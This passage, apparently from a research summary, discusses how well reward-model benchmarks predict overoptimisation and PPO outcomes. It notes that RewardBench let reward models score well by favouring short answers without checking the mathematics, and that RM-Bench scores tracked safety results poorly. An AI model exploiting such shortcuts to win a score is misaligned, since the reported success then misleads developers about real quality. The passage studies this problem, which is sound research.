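The RewardBench design in the top row predicted almost nothing. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones were generally much longer, so a reward model could do well by favouring short answers without checking any mathematics. The best designs removed this shortcut by using solutions from many models, and counted a success only when a right answer beat every wrong one.

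Kim and colleagues also report that the tests that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best at predicting PPO results. One test with an r² of about 0.9 for overoptimisation had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. They interpret this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmark design, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because they ran PPO with only nine or ten reward models per policy.

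Outside mathematics, the evidence is thinner. With nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, the team's design predicted results on code better than RewardBench or RM-Bench, a similar benchmark, did. On safety, the design's rank correlation with results was above 0.6, but the linear relationship was not statistically significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with safety results, so a developer who used them to choose a reward model would have tended to get a worse one.
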